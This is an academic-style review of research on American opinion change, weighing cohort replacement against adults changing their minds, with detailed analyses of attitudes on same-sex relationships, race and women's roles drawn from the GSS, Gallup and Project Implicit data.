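Four years is a short time in an adult life. If 1% of adults make a lasting change every two years, opinion shifts by about 23 points between 1972 and 2018 when they all move in the same direction, and not at all when half move each way. Repeated cross-sections cover these longer periods and show the net change.

Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared 283 General Social Survey variables between and within birth cohorts from 1972 to 2018. He classified answers as liberal or conservative by whether self-described liberals or conservatives tended to give them. Of the 224 questions about opinions and attitudes, recent cohorts were more liberal than early ones on 62% and more conservative on 5%. Within cohorts, Americans became more liberal on 51% and more conservative on 11%. The remaining questions had no political lean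 or no trend.

These results partly support both sides. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them on 69% of the variables. Hout merged 118 birth years into 32 groups, to match the 32 surveys, so that cohorts would not have an advantage from being more numerous. Yet a liberal drift within cohorts on half of all opinion questions is hard to explain if adults never change their minds. The drift mixes the effects of events with those of ageing, as the previous section explained, and Hout's count gives a tiny shift the same weight as a large one.

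On premarital sex, Hout found no significant change within cohorts, while Kiley and Vaisey found some updating among individuals in panel data. The findings are compatible, since individuals may have moved in opposite directions, leaving the cohort average about the same.

Marijuana is the harder case. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalisation and concluded that replacement had been the main cause of recent change. But Hout reports that support among all adults rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, and that people born after the 1950s differed little from those born in 1954. Replacement therefore cannot account for most of the rise, and many adults must have changed their minds. The panels may have shown little of this because the equation's constant partly absorbed a broad shift. When Vaisey and Kiley analysed the panels separately, they also found some support for updating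 on marijuana in at least one.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used data that followed the same individuals for much longer. He analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six panels in Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the United States. He found strong evidence that adults make lasting changes as they move through life, and that these partly depend on their earlier experiences. However, the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated widely from year to year, which fits Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion that most changes in answers are temporary.

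### Marriage, work and retirement

If adults update their views, big changes in their circumstances should be among the main causes. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) argues that the amount of change alone cannot distinguish between the theories. The settled dispositions model predicts little adult change, but so does the theory that people's views reflect their position in society, because most adults' positions are stable most of the time. The two theories' predictions should differ when someone's position changes.

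He looked at six such events: marrying, having a first child, losing a spouse through separation or death, starting a first job, becoming unemployed and retiring. His data came from four long panels in Germany, Switzerland and Britain and covered 40 political measures, including attitudes to immigration, gender roles and public spending. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in people who went through an event with the change over the same period in similar people who did not. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everybody, such as an election.

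The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 43 of the 240 estimates were statistically significant, and the median among those was 0.03. Marriage and parenthood, for instance, shifted political views little on average.

Starting work was the main exception. It shifted attitudes to immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, mostly in a conservative direction, and lowered trust in other people. The effects were largest among people who started work early, and often among those with little interest in politics. Keskintürk notes that most of these people were in their early twenties or younger, so the changes may be part of growing up rather than a result of adult experience.

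His design would miss an event that pushes people in opposite directions. If fatherhood made half of new fathers more traditional about gender roles and the other half less so, the estimated average effect would be close to zero. The design would also miss the effects of many small experiences over time. A third of the individual response trajectories did change by more than a quarter of the scale, although he cannot say how much of that was error. The study therefore casts doubt on six particular causes of adult change, but it does not show that adults do not change.

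### How much change is a lot?

Some of the disagreement about whether adults change comes from treating it as a yes-or-no question. Edelmann, Kiley, Vaisey, Keskintürk and colleagues make this criticism of their own earlier work as well as their critics' in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They measured how much of the lasting variation in people's answers comes from individuals changing over time rather than from differences that were there at the start. Across about 610 items from seven surveys in five countries, change within individuals was common but accounted for only a small share of that variation. It was less common among US college graduates than among other Americans.

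A change that accounts for a small share of the variation in people's scores can still be large for a society. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 25 points, and everyone's score rises steadily by 10 points during the survey. By a simple measure, the rise accounts for about 1% of the variation, because people differ so much from one another, even though it moves the national average by 10 points.

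When the generations nearly agree on a question, even rare changes of mind can move average opinion more than cohort replacement does. If adult life lasts 60 years, about 3% of adults are new every two years. This moves average opinion by 1.7 points if newcomers differ from the people they replace by 50 points, but by only 0.3 if they differ by 10. If 1% of adults changed their minds in the same direction over the same period, average opinion would move by a full point.

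Supporters of the settled dispositions model can still claim that most changed answers do not last, at least among American adults over two to four years. Seeing someone switch sides on a moral question is therefore weak evidence of a permanent change. Supporters can also point out that marriage, parenthood and unemployment seem to shift political views very little, and that lasting differences between people mostly existed before the surveys began.

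Those who believe in updating can claim that lasting adult change happens, that it adds up over decades, and that it can happen within a few years on issues such as same-sex marriage. Vaisey and Kiley do not dispute this, and they say that an attitude that stayed settled during their panels could still change durably if circumstances changed.

Neither side's evidence shows directly when the baselines formed. The youngest people in the GSS panels were 18, and Kiley and Vaisey infer that most views had taken shape before then because they found little later change. Researchers would need panels that start in childhood or adolescence to observe the baselines forming, and Kiley and Vaisey describe such panels as rare.

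## Same-sex relationships and marriage

In 1973, 11.8% of American adults said in the GSS that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all". By 2018, 58.3% did. Few moral views tracked by polls have changed so much, and researchers have analysed the causes of this change more often than most. Cohort replacement and changed minds both contributed, but in very different proportions from decade to decade. The surveys are all American, and attitudes in other countries may have changed differently.

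### How unusual the change was

In *Moving a Mountain*, the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld (2017) calculated how fast answers changed on 483 GSS attitude questions, each asked at least three times over ten years or more. Answers to the median question moved by 0.24 percentage points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest total change on any of the questions.

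The exact ranking depends on choices such as the starting year and how to count people who neither agree nor disagree. Support for legal marijuana rose about as fast over the same years. But most attitudes barely move. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and in 2016 the figure was 43.9%. A general drift towards liberal views therefore can't explain the change in opinion on gay rights.

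### Changed minds and new cohorts

Dawn Baunach (2011) found in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* that opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 52% over that period. Roughly 13 of the 19 points came from change within cohorts, and the rest came from cohort replacement.

Kranjac and Wagmiller used the question about same-sex relations, which let them cover a longer period, and they split that period at 1991 and 2002. They counted only "not wrong at all" as acceptance, so a move from "always wrong" to "sometimes wrong" does not count as a change. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

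| Period | Rise in acceptance | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The text of their manuscript mistakenly gives the total rise as 37 points. Their table gives 47.0, the three periods add up to 47.0, and the survey percentages quoted above differ by 46.5. The same table lists 37.0 as the percentage of the change due to cohort replacement, so that number was probably copied into the text by mistake. The two components for the full period add up to 44.6, so the fitted line does not account for 2.4 points of the rise.

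The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are easier to compare. Change within cohorts was −0.26 points a year in the first period, +0.87 in the second and +1.31 in the third. Replacement added about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.51 points a year in the same periods. Most of the surge therefore came from people changing their minds, though replacement alone would have made Americans noticeably more accepting over 45 years.

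Replacement seems to speed up, but the gap between generations may not have widened much. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's logistic regression, which measures differences in odds rather than percentage points, the gap between successive birth years was nearly the same in all three periods. The same gap in odds amounts to fewer percentage points when almost everybody disapproves than when opinion is divided. For people born 60 years apart, it would mean acceptance of 5% among the older group and 20% among the younger in a hostile period, and 32% and 69% in an evenly split one. So the arrival of new cohorts raised average acceptance more after 1991 partly because older people had also become more accepting.

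The newer cohorts' attitudes differed partly because they had more education, went to church less and held other political views. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for these characteristics, along with race, region and family structure, the replacement effect for the whole period fell by 46%, while the within-cohort effect changed by only 6% to 8%. Adults of all kinds were changing their minds, and changes in the population's makeup had little to do with it.

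### Eighteen years in which little seemed to happen

Between 1973 and 1990, Americans' acceptance of same-sex relationships stayed between 11.8% and 15.8%. Younger cohorts were more accepting than the ones they replaced, which added about a quarter of a percentage point a year, but every cohort was becoming less accepting at about the same rate. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so views looked fixed in the polls.

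Kranjac and Wagmiller describe these cohorts as growing less accepting as they aged, while Rosenfeld says that American society was making every generation more hostile in those years. The decomposition cannot show which account is right. But if the effect of ageing was constant, the period trend must have been 1.1 points a year higher in the second period than in the first, and another 0.4 points higher in the third than in the second.

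A loss of only a quarter of a point a year within cohorts was enough to cancel the effect of more tolerant newcomers for 18 years.

### Why every generation turned at once

The share of Americans who thought gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. According to Rosenfeld, the Silent Generation (then about 60 on average), Baby Boomers (about 40) and Generation X (about 20) all began to soften their views at about the same time and continued to do so. People in their sixties were revising a moral view they had held since at least the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults' moral outlook is fixed. This pattern is also consistent with the panel evidence, in which gay rights was the clearest case of lasting individual change.

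The young may still have been more flexible. Rosenfeld notes that Generation X and later the Millennials became much more accepting in their first few years as adults. He connects this with leaving home and meeting a wider range of people.

He considers four explanations for the change in opinion. One is that political leaders changed what they said. Until 1992, national politicians who mentioned gay people had been hostile. Bill Clinton, running for president that year, promised to let gay people serve in the military and included them in his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination. Research on public opinion suggests that leaders are most persuasive on subjects where people lack experience of their own, and most heterosexual Americans did not knowingly have gay friends.

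The timing is nearly all the evidence that Clinton's campaign caused the change, and Rosenfeld calls it suggestive but not proof. The GSS did not ask the question in 1992, so the fall could have begun before Clinton was a well-known candidate. Acceptance also continued to rise after Clinton signed two laws that gay activists regarded as serious defeats, one of which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. So even if his campaign started the change, something else must have sustained it.

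Personal contact is a better candidate for that. The AIDS crisis pushed many gay men to organise politically, which required them to come out. In *Newsweek* polls, the share of adults who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. Rosenfeld found that people who did were much more likely to support same-sex marriage, even when he compared people of the same generation, party and region. By his estimate, someone who would otherwise have a 35% chance of supporting it has a 53% chance if they have a gay friend.

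The association could still be due to selection, because gay people tend to come out to those they expect to be supportive. Rosenfeld argues that if selection explained everything, the association would have disappeared once he controlled for the other predictors of support. That argument is too strong, because two Republicans of the same age in the same state can differ greatly in tolerance, and their gay friends would notice the difference when deciding whether to come out to them.

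Even if the whole association were causal, it would explain only part of the rise. Another 44% of adults acquired a gay friend or acquaintance between 1985 and 2008. If each of them became 18 points more likely to support marriage, national support would have risen by about 8 points. In the GSS it rose by about 27 points between 1988 and 2008. Contact may have had wider effects, for example when people with gay friends influenced those without, but the polls can't measure them. Rosenfeld notes that gay friendships became a majority experience about 17 years before support for marriage became a majority view. He infers that contact works slowly, but with a lag that long, many other trends would also fit the rise in support.

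A third explanation is framing, meaning the terms in which people discuss an issue. Campaigners increasingly presented same-sex marriage as a matter of love, commitment and equal rights, while their opponents presented homosexuality as a sin or an illness. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting after reading arguments that gay rights need not be a religious question. These experiments show that framing can change attitudes, and the polls do not show this for Clinton or contact. But the changes may not last, and nobody has shown how much of the national trend came from the new framing.

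Rosenfeld's example is Massachusetts, whose highest court ordered the state to allow same-sex marriage. The governor, the Catholic Church and well-funded conservative groups tried to overturn the decision with a constitutional amendment. Supporters of same-sex marriage introduced legislators to married same-sex couples from their districts, and the amendment failed after three sessions. Rosenfeld credits the couples' example, so it is hard to say whether the amendment failed because of framing or contact.

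He rejects money as the explanation, because the opponents of gay rights had more of it. In the early 1990s the main national groups that opposed gay rights had more than ten times the income of the main groups that supported them, and as late as 2010 the supporters were collecting about a third as much as their opponents.

Kranjac and Wagmiller focus more on legalisation. They expected within-cohort change to grow stronger after Massachusetts and other states allowed same-sex marriage, and it did. Acceptance of same-sex relations also rose from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018, before and after *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. They call this indirect support for the idea that legalisation changed attitudes, which seems right. Acceptance was already rising by 1.9 points a year after 2004, so nine points in four years is only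 slightly faster. Opinion had also turned more than a decade before the first legal marriages.

Polls taken close to the two events show no immediate jump in support. Gallup (2023) reports that 42% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in early May 2004, the month the first weddings took place in Massachusetts, and 37% did in August 2005. Support was 60% in the month before the *Obergefell* ruling, 58% in the month after it and 61% a year later. Legalisation may have helped to secure a change that was under way, and it may have affected some states more than others. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention one study in which anti-gay sentiment rose after the federal ruling in some states that had not passed a same-sex marriage law themselves.

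None of this evidence isolates a cause, and the explanations are compatible. A politician's support can make it easier for people to come out, and people who know a gay couple may find an argument about commitment more convincing.

### The decline since 2022

Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports 65% support in May 2026, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. It dropped to 64% in 2023 and is now 62%, the lowest since 2016.

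Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points, according to the Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* (2026), so a change from one year to the next means little. The fall over several years is more convincing, partly because other pollsters have found it too. The Public Religion Research Institute recorded a decline from 69% in 2022 to 65%, as reported in Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*. The same article reports much lower support, 54%, in an Economist/YouGov poll from July 2026. That poll has consistently found lower support than the others, and 13% of its respondents said they were not sure, so it is a poor guide to the trend unless compared with its own earlier results.

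The GSS shows a weaker version of the same turn. In *Sexual morality*, Downey tracked answers to the survey's question about same-sex relations up to 2024 and found that opposition fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990 but has risen a little since 2020. He estimated an effect for each birth year and each survey year, and the recent rise appeared in the survey-year effects, which makes it a period effect. His model leaves out age, so its long trends are uncertain, but a steady ageing effect could not produce a sudden change in the trend.

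Republicans account for most of the decline. In 2021 and 2022, 55% of them supported same-sex marriage, and by 2026, 37% did. Support fell six points among independents, to 67%, and stayed at 87% among Democrats. Some of the Republican decline could be due to supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, but switching parties does not change the national figure, which also fell.

Replacement cannot explain a fall this fast. Only about 7% of adults are new after four years. To lower national support by six points, the newcomers would have to be about 90 points less supportive than the people who died, and they are almost certainly more supportive. Gallup (2025) found in its May poll that 76% of adults under 35 considered same-sex relations morally acceptable, against 57% of those aged 55 and over. Replacement probably added about a point to national support over the four years, so support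 among people who were adults throughout must have fallen slightly more than the polls suggest.

People therefore changed their minds, and some later changed them back. The reversal is small so far. Support remains 38 points above its 1996 level, and Republicans' views on the morality of gay relationships have returned to where they were between 2005 and 2014, not to where they were in the 1980s.

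The fall in support also bears on the earlier explanations. Americans still have gay friends, and same-sex marriage is still legal nationwide. The Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports more than 800,000 married same-sex couples by 2025. But the message from some leaders changed. The Southern Baptist Convention called for the reversal of *Obergefell* in 2025, and legislators in at least 11 states introduced measures calling for a ban, though most did not advance. If people follow the leaders they trust, one would expect support to fall mostly among Republicans, as it did. But Republican politicians may instead have been following their voters, and the polls do not show which moved first.

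### Volunteers at the Project Implicit website

A much larger body of data suggests a wider reversal, especially among the young. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) uses tests that volunteers take on Project Implicit, a website where anyone can measure their own biases. The full series covers 9.5 million US respondents from 2007 to 2024, of whom 2.5 million took a test in 2021 or later. It includes attitudes to sexuality, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight, and, since 2020, to transgender people.

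Respondents complete two measures. For the explicit measure, they rate their preference on a seven-point scale from +3 (strong preference for straight people) to −3 (strong preference for gay people), where 0 is no preference. The implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can. Someone who is faster when "straight" shares a key with "good" than when "gay" does is scored as having a bias in favour of straight people. The score is the difference in speed divided by how much the person's response times vary. Psychologists dispute how much the score reveals about an individual, so the researchers use it only for averages of large groups.

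The sample is not representative. On the sexuality test, 66% of respondents were women, 54% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, and the average age was under 28. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted each month's respondents to keep the proportions of gender, race, education, age and politics constant, so that changes in this mix would not look like changes in attitude. They then fitted a statistical model to the data up to 2020 and compared its forecast with the data that followed.

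Between 2007 and the end of 2024, the implicit preference for straight people fell from 0.31 to 0.12 and the explicit preference from 0.61 to 0.08, with nearly all of the decline before 2021. Attitudes to age, disability and weight changed much less, and implicit bias in these areas barely changed or increased. The model forecast that the preference for straight people would keep falling.

Instead, bias on all seven subjects, including race, rose slightly between 2021 and 2024. Bias on sexuality rose 9% on the implicit measure and 10% on the explicit one. These percentages look large because the scores started close to zero. Both scores rose by about 0.01, and the explicit scale runs from −3 to +3. The explicit score had fallen by about 0.53 since 2007, so the rise undid around 2% of that decline. Nearly every monthly result was also within the model's 95% range. It is fairer to say that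 the long decline stopped than that it reversed.

The averages conceal larger movements among particular groups. The following table gives the explicit preference for straight people, rounded to two decimals.

| Group | Start of 2021 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
| Younger | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Older | 0.24 | 0.27 | +0.02 |
| Liberals | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
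| Conservatives | 0.82 | 1.11 | +0.29 |

Conservatives became clearly more biased and liberals slightly less so, which agrees with Gallup's polls. Younger respondents, whom the paper defines as under 25 in one passage and under 20 in others, changed more than older ones. Their score on the implicit measure rose from 0.02 to 0.07, which Charlesworth and colleagues report as a 242% increase, while older respondents' score rose from 0.26 to 0.27. This surprised the researchers, because before 2020 young people had usually been the quickest to become less biased.

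However, the young respondents remained less biased than the old, and their average on the explicit measure moved from a mild preference for gay people to no preference. This shift does not necessarily mean that they began to disapprove of gay people, because the measure records which group a person likes more, not whether they think same-sex relationships are wrong or same-sex marriage should be legal.

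The figure for the young is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Young liberals moved about 0.12 points towards gay people on the explicit measure, and young conservatives moved about 0.25 points away. These movements roughly cancel out because the sample has far more liberals than conservatives. For the young as a whole to move by 0.16, young people who were neither liberal nor conservative would have had to move by more than half a point, more than any group in the table did. The two sets of figures may use different age limits or weights. Until that is clear, the size of the shift among the young is doubtful.

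Charlesworth and colleagues could not identify a cause for the rise in anti-gay bias. States that voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 already had more bias, but it did not rise faster there. Google searches related to the accusation that gay adults "groom" children rose at about the same time, but monthly increases in searches did not consistently precede increases in bias. The researchers suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity, political conflict and hostile online content acted together, but they acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

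### New minds or new cohorts among the young

The Project Implicit figures could reflect changed minds, a new cohort or a change in who takes the test. To guard against the last, the researchers weighted the responses and compared groups of respondents. They found the same trends among first-time and repeat respondents, and among people who came for a school or work assignment and people who heard about the site from others. But weighting only balances the characteristics that researchers measure. If young conservatives with strong views became more likely to visit the site after 2020, the results could be mistaken for a change in attitudes.

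They also believe they have ruled out cohort replacement, because an analysis by year of birth led to the same conclusions. This is convincing for older people, since Generation X had nearly the same members in 2021 and 2024, but less convincing for the young. Someone who was 18 in 2021 was 21 by the end of 2024 and had left the group that stops at 20, so that group was made up largely of different people in the two years. The youngest birth group includes everyone born since 1997 and gains new members every year. Its average can rise because later-born teenagers join it, even if no earlier member changes their mind.

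Representative polls offer little evidence that a more hostile cohort is coming of age. Gallup (2024) found that 72% of adults under 35 considered same-sex relations morally acceptable in May 2024, and the share was 76% a year later. Each figure comes from fewer than 300 people, so the rise may be due to chance, but young adults were the most accepting age group both times. These polls don't include teenagers, so a change among 16-year-olds would take several years to appear.

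In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Survey Center on American Life, 2026), Cox, Grace and Shields reply to Charlesworth. Citing a comparison of men born in different decades, they say that Generation Z men are no more conservative on gay rights than the oldest Millennials and much more liberal than Generation X and Baby Boomer men. Generation Z women are more supportive than Generation Z men, and the gap between the sexes on cultural questions is wider in Generation Z than in any other generation.

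Cox and colleagues do find that the share of Americans who say the country needs to do more to ensure equal rights for gay and lesbian people fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025. They think this is because many people now see gay Americans as influential and well represented, and so as needing less help. That might also explain why young people on Project Implicit stopped preferring gay people to straight people without turning against them, though nobody has tested this.

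If Generation Z men hold roughly the same views as the oldest Millennials, cohort replacement is still raising acceptance, because they are replacing much less accepting generations. This will continue for decades unless living adults become less accepting, as they did before 1991. But cohort replacement will have less effect once Millennials are the ones dying, because the men replacing them will be no more accepting than they are.

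## Race and gender attitudes

In 1942, 30% of white Americans said that white and Black children should go to the same schools, and by 1984, 90% said so. White Americans have been much slower to support policies that would make up for the effects of segregation. In the General Social Survey from 2014 to 2018, 84% of white adults opposed preferring Black workers in hiring and promotion (Morgan 2022, *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities*). Opinions on school integration and on these policies changed at different times, and cohort replacement contributed much more to some changes than to others.

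Opinion on women's roles changed quickly for a while and then slowed. People born after about 1967 no longer reached adulthood with less traditional views than people born just before them, so gender attitudes are a good case for studying what happens to cohort replacement when generations stop differing. Nearly all the evidence on race and gender attitudes is American.

### What the race questions measure

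Some survey questions about race are about principles of equal treatment, such as whether the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people. Others are about policy, such as whether to bus children between school districts to integrate schools. Political scientists also measure what they call racial resentment, partly by asking whether people agree that Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and that Black Americans should do the same without special favours.

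Researchers disagree about how to interpret the answers on policy and resentment. The sociologist Lawrence Bobo and his colleagues argue that opposition to compensatory policies is a newer form of racism, because it can only flourish among white people who think other groups less deserving of help. Others argue that many of these respondents simply dislike government intervention. Morgan doubts that everyone who rejects special help is a racist, but he thinks that clearly racist attitudes are more common than the lowest figures for open prejudice suggest. Between 2014 and 2018, 17% of white adults said they would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person, 21% rated white people as more intelligent than Black people, and 31% rated Black people as lazier.

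The true figures may be higher. Most public opinion researchers think that people tone down such answers when they face an interviewer. If more people learn what not to say over time, surveys will show prejudice falling even if private opinions stay the same.

### Race in the 1970s and 1980s

Davis split the change on five race questions between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. He measured the change in Yule's Q, and the last two columns of this table show shares of that change, calculated from his figures. He included only white respondents on the first three questions.

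| Answer | 1972–74 | 1987–89 | Share from replacement | Share within cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes laws against interracial marriage | 61% | 73% | 75% | 25% |
| Denies that white people have a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhood | 55% | 74% | 32% | 68% |
| Would vote for a law against discrimination in house sales | 34% | 53% | 39% | 61% |
| Favours busing | 14% | 28% | 31% | 69% |

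Whether a question concerns principle or policy does not predict how much of the change in attitudes came from cohort replacement. Interracial marriage and segregated neighbourhoods are both questions of principle, but replacement accounted for three-quarters of the change on interracial marriage and a third of the change on neighbourhoods. Busing and open housing are questions of policy, and replacement's share of the change on them was similar to its share on neighbourhoods.

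Replacement was so important for attitudes to interracial marriage because the generations were far apart. Among white people born up to 1946, opposition to laws against interracial marriage rose by almost 10 points with each decade of birth. Within cohorts, white adults' opposition to the laws rose by roughly 5 points in the late 1970s, fell by 6 in the early 1980s and rose by 4 in the late 1980s. The national figure hardly moved in the early 1980s, because more tolerant new adults offset the fall within cohorts. At the end of the period, 27% of white adults still supported the laws or said they did not know.

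Davis's fifth question was whether the country spends too little on improving the conditions of Black people. The share who thought so rose only from 32% to 34%. Cohort replacement added about 5 points over the whole period, but change within cohorts subtracted about 3. Most of the decline within cohorts came in the late 1970s, when support fell by more than 10 points. Support for spending on welfare and on big cities fell at least as much in those years, so Davis treats the fall as part of a general turn against government spending, from which support recovered during the 1980s.

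Averaged over all five questions, cohort replacement accounted for 47% of the change and change within cohorts for 53%. Race was the only one of Davis's six topics on which opinion within cohorts became more liberal overall. As far as Davis could tell, a cohort in its sixties changed about as much as one in its thirties. Across all his topics, he ran 123 tests of whether some cohorts changed faster than others. Only one showed a reliable difference, and another 17 were borderline.

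In the 1980s many people believed that racism was growing among young white adults. *Young white adults*, an analysis of 12 questions on racial policy, found no sign of lower tolerance among those who came of age in that decade, and few significant changes from year to year between 1984 and 1990. The analysis assumes that ageing has no effect. If people become less tolerant as they age, a less tolerant generation could have looked at least as tolerant as its elders because it was still young.

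### Acceptance of Black neighbours and relatives since the 1990s

Differences between cohorts on questions of principle remained large for decades. Hout measured how closely people's answers correlated with their year of birth, controlling for survey year, and with survey year, controlling for year of birth. For four racial questions among the 25 variables that changed most, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.24 with year of birth and 0.13 to 0.16 with survey year. The questions concerned segregated neighbourhoods, housing discrimination, a close relative marrying a Black person, and whether Black people should push in where they are not wanted.

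These correlations don't measure shares of the change, and their order is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier version of the work, *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, Hout (2020) reported that survey year mattered more than birth cohort for attitudes to marrying and living near people of another race. He controlled for age only in the earlier version, which may explain the reversal, since age, year and cohort can each account for the same steady trend.

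Opposition to housing discrimination rose with each cohort of Americans born from 1918 to 1954, but people born between 1960 and 1996 are no more opposed to it than those born in 1954. Acceptance of interracial marriage differs by about one standard deviation between the earliest and latest cohorts. It also rose within cohorts, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the early 1990s and, more slowly, by another third between 1996 and 2018.

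Immigration complicates all of these figures. Hout's trends on race become noticeably smaller when he controls for characteristics such as ethnicity and education, and he thinks that growing Hispanic and Asian populations reduced prejudice in the country as a whole. In Morgan's data, the effect seems to depend on the question. Hispanic adults are less likely than white adults to oppose a close relative marrying a Black person (7% versus 17%), but more likely to rate Black people as lazier than white people (47% versus 31%). A growing Hispanic population would therefore raise average acceptance of interracial marriage and also make the stereotype more common, even if nobody changed their mind.

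### Resentment and policy since 2012

Hout describes white Americans' racial resentment as changing "little and late". They agreed about as strongly in 2010 as in the 1990s that Black Americans should work their way up without special favours, and cohorts differed only slightly. Then, from about 2012 or 2014 to 2018, agreement fell by 0.3 standard deviations.

Morgan estimated how much of the recent change came from population turnover. He used white adults' answers from 2006 to 2012 to fit a model that predicts attitudes from birth cohort, gender, education and social class. He then projected how attitudes would have moved after 2012 if only the population's makeup had changed, and treated the rest of the observed change as a period effect.

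He applied this to three scales, each combining several questions. Between 2012 and 2018, prejudice fell by 0.23 standard deviations, resentment by 0.33 and opposition to compensatory policies by 0.40. The change in the population's makeup accounts for 21% of the fall in prejudice, 10% in resentment and 5% in opposition to the policies. Morgan writes that it explains about 20% of the fall in resentment, but his coefficients give half that, and the 20% fits prejudice instead.

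Three of the four items in the resentment scale also appear among the questions that Morgan lists under prejudice or policy, so the results for resentment unsurprisingly lie between those for the other two scales.

Morgan's method could miss some cohort replacement. *You Would Choose Now*, a blog analysis of the GSS, shows that opposition to affirmative action was almost the same among people born in the 1940s, 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and has declined steeply among those born later. Morgan fitted his model to surveys from 2006 to 2012, when few adults came from these later cohorts, so it might underestimate how liberal they are. He would then have counted the change caused by their arrival as a period effect.

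The error can't be large, though. With a 60-year adult life, only about 10% of adults would have been replaced in the six years to 2018. If newcomers were a full standard deviation less resentful than the people they replaced, which is the size of the gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts on interracial marriage, replacement would have lowered average resentment by 0.1 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.33. Most of the change must have come from people who were adults throughout, and *You Would Choose Now* also shows a downward trend after controlling for the mix of cohorts.

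White Democrats and independents became much less racially resentful, while white Republicans held on to their views. Since 2016, resentment has predicted white Americans' party and vote more strongly than before. Morgan argues that this is largely because sympathy for Black Americans grew among people who already leaned left, whereas many researchers thought that Donald Trump's campaign had activated a white racial identity. He attributes the growth in sympathy to the movement for racial justice, although he did not measure people's exposure to it. Most of the shift was visible in 2018, before the protests of 2020.

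Open prejudice is the weakest part of his evidence for changed minds. By 2020 the fall in prejudice that turnover could not explain was 0.12, with a standard error of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The 2020 figures are also less comparable with the earlier samples because they come from re-interviewing people first surveyed in 2016 and 2018.

### Women's roles from 1972 to 1989

Across the GSS's questions about gender roles from 1972 to 1988, replacement contributed steadily to the decline of traditional views, while the contribution of changed minds varied from survey to survey. On three of Davis's questions, the share who disagreed that women should leave running the country to men rose from 62% to 75%, the share who would vote for a woman for president rose from 74% to 84%, and the share who approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her rose from 65% to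 78%.

The table averages the three questions. Figures are in Yule's Q, where 0.08 is about 4 percentage points.

| Source of change | Early to late 1970s | Late 1970s to early 1980s | Early to late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Within cohorts | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.01 |

Cohort replacement raised support by a similar amount in each of the three intervals. Change within cohorts was large in the middle interval, between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, and close to zero in the other two. Replacement accounted for 59% of the change on these three questions over the whole period, but for less than a third of the change in the middle interval.

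Attitudes to abortion, which Davis grouped with gender, changed differently. Support for allowing an unmarried woman to have a legal abortion fell from 48% to 42% between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Nearly all of the change came from within cohorts rather than from replacement. Similarly, *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026), which covers GSS surveys up to 2022, finds only minimal differences between generations and larger ones between survey years. Americans became more conservative on abortion during the Reagan presidency, more liberal in the 1990s and sharply more conservative around the turn of the century. They have gradually become more liberal since.

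### The stall

Attitudes toward women's roles changed more slowly because successive cohorts stopped differing. Hout found that each cohort up to those born in 1966 rejected the idea of the male breadwinner more firmly than the one before it, but people born over the following 30 years held very similar views. Rates of full-time work followed the same pattern. Hout borrows the sociologist Paula England's term for this, a "stalled" gender revolution. The breadwinner question ranked 13th of 283 variables for differences between cohorts but 162nd for change within them, so the main source of change disappeared when new cohorts stopped differing from earlier ones.

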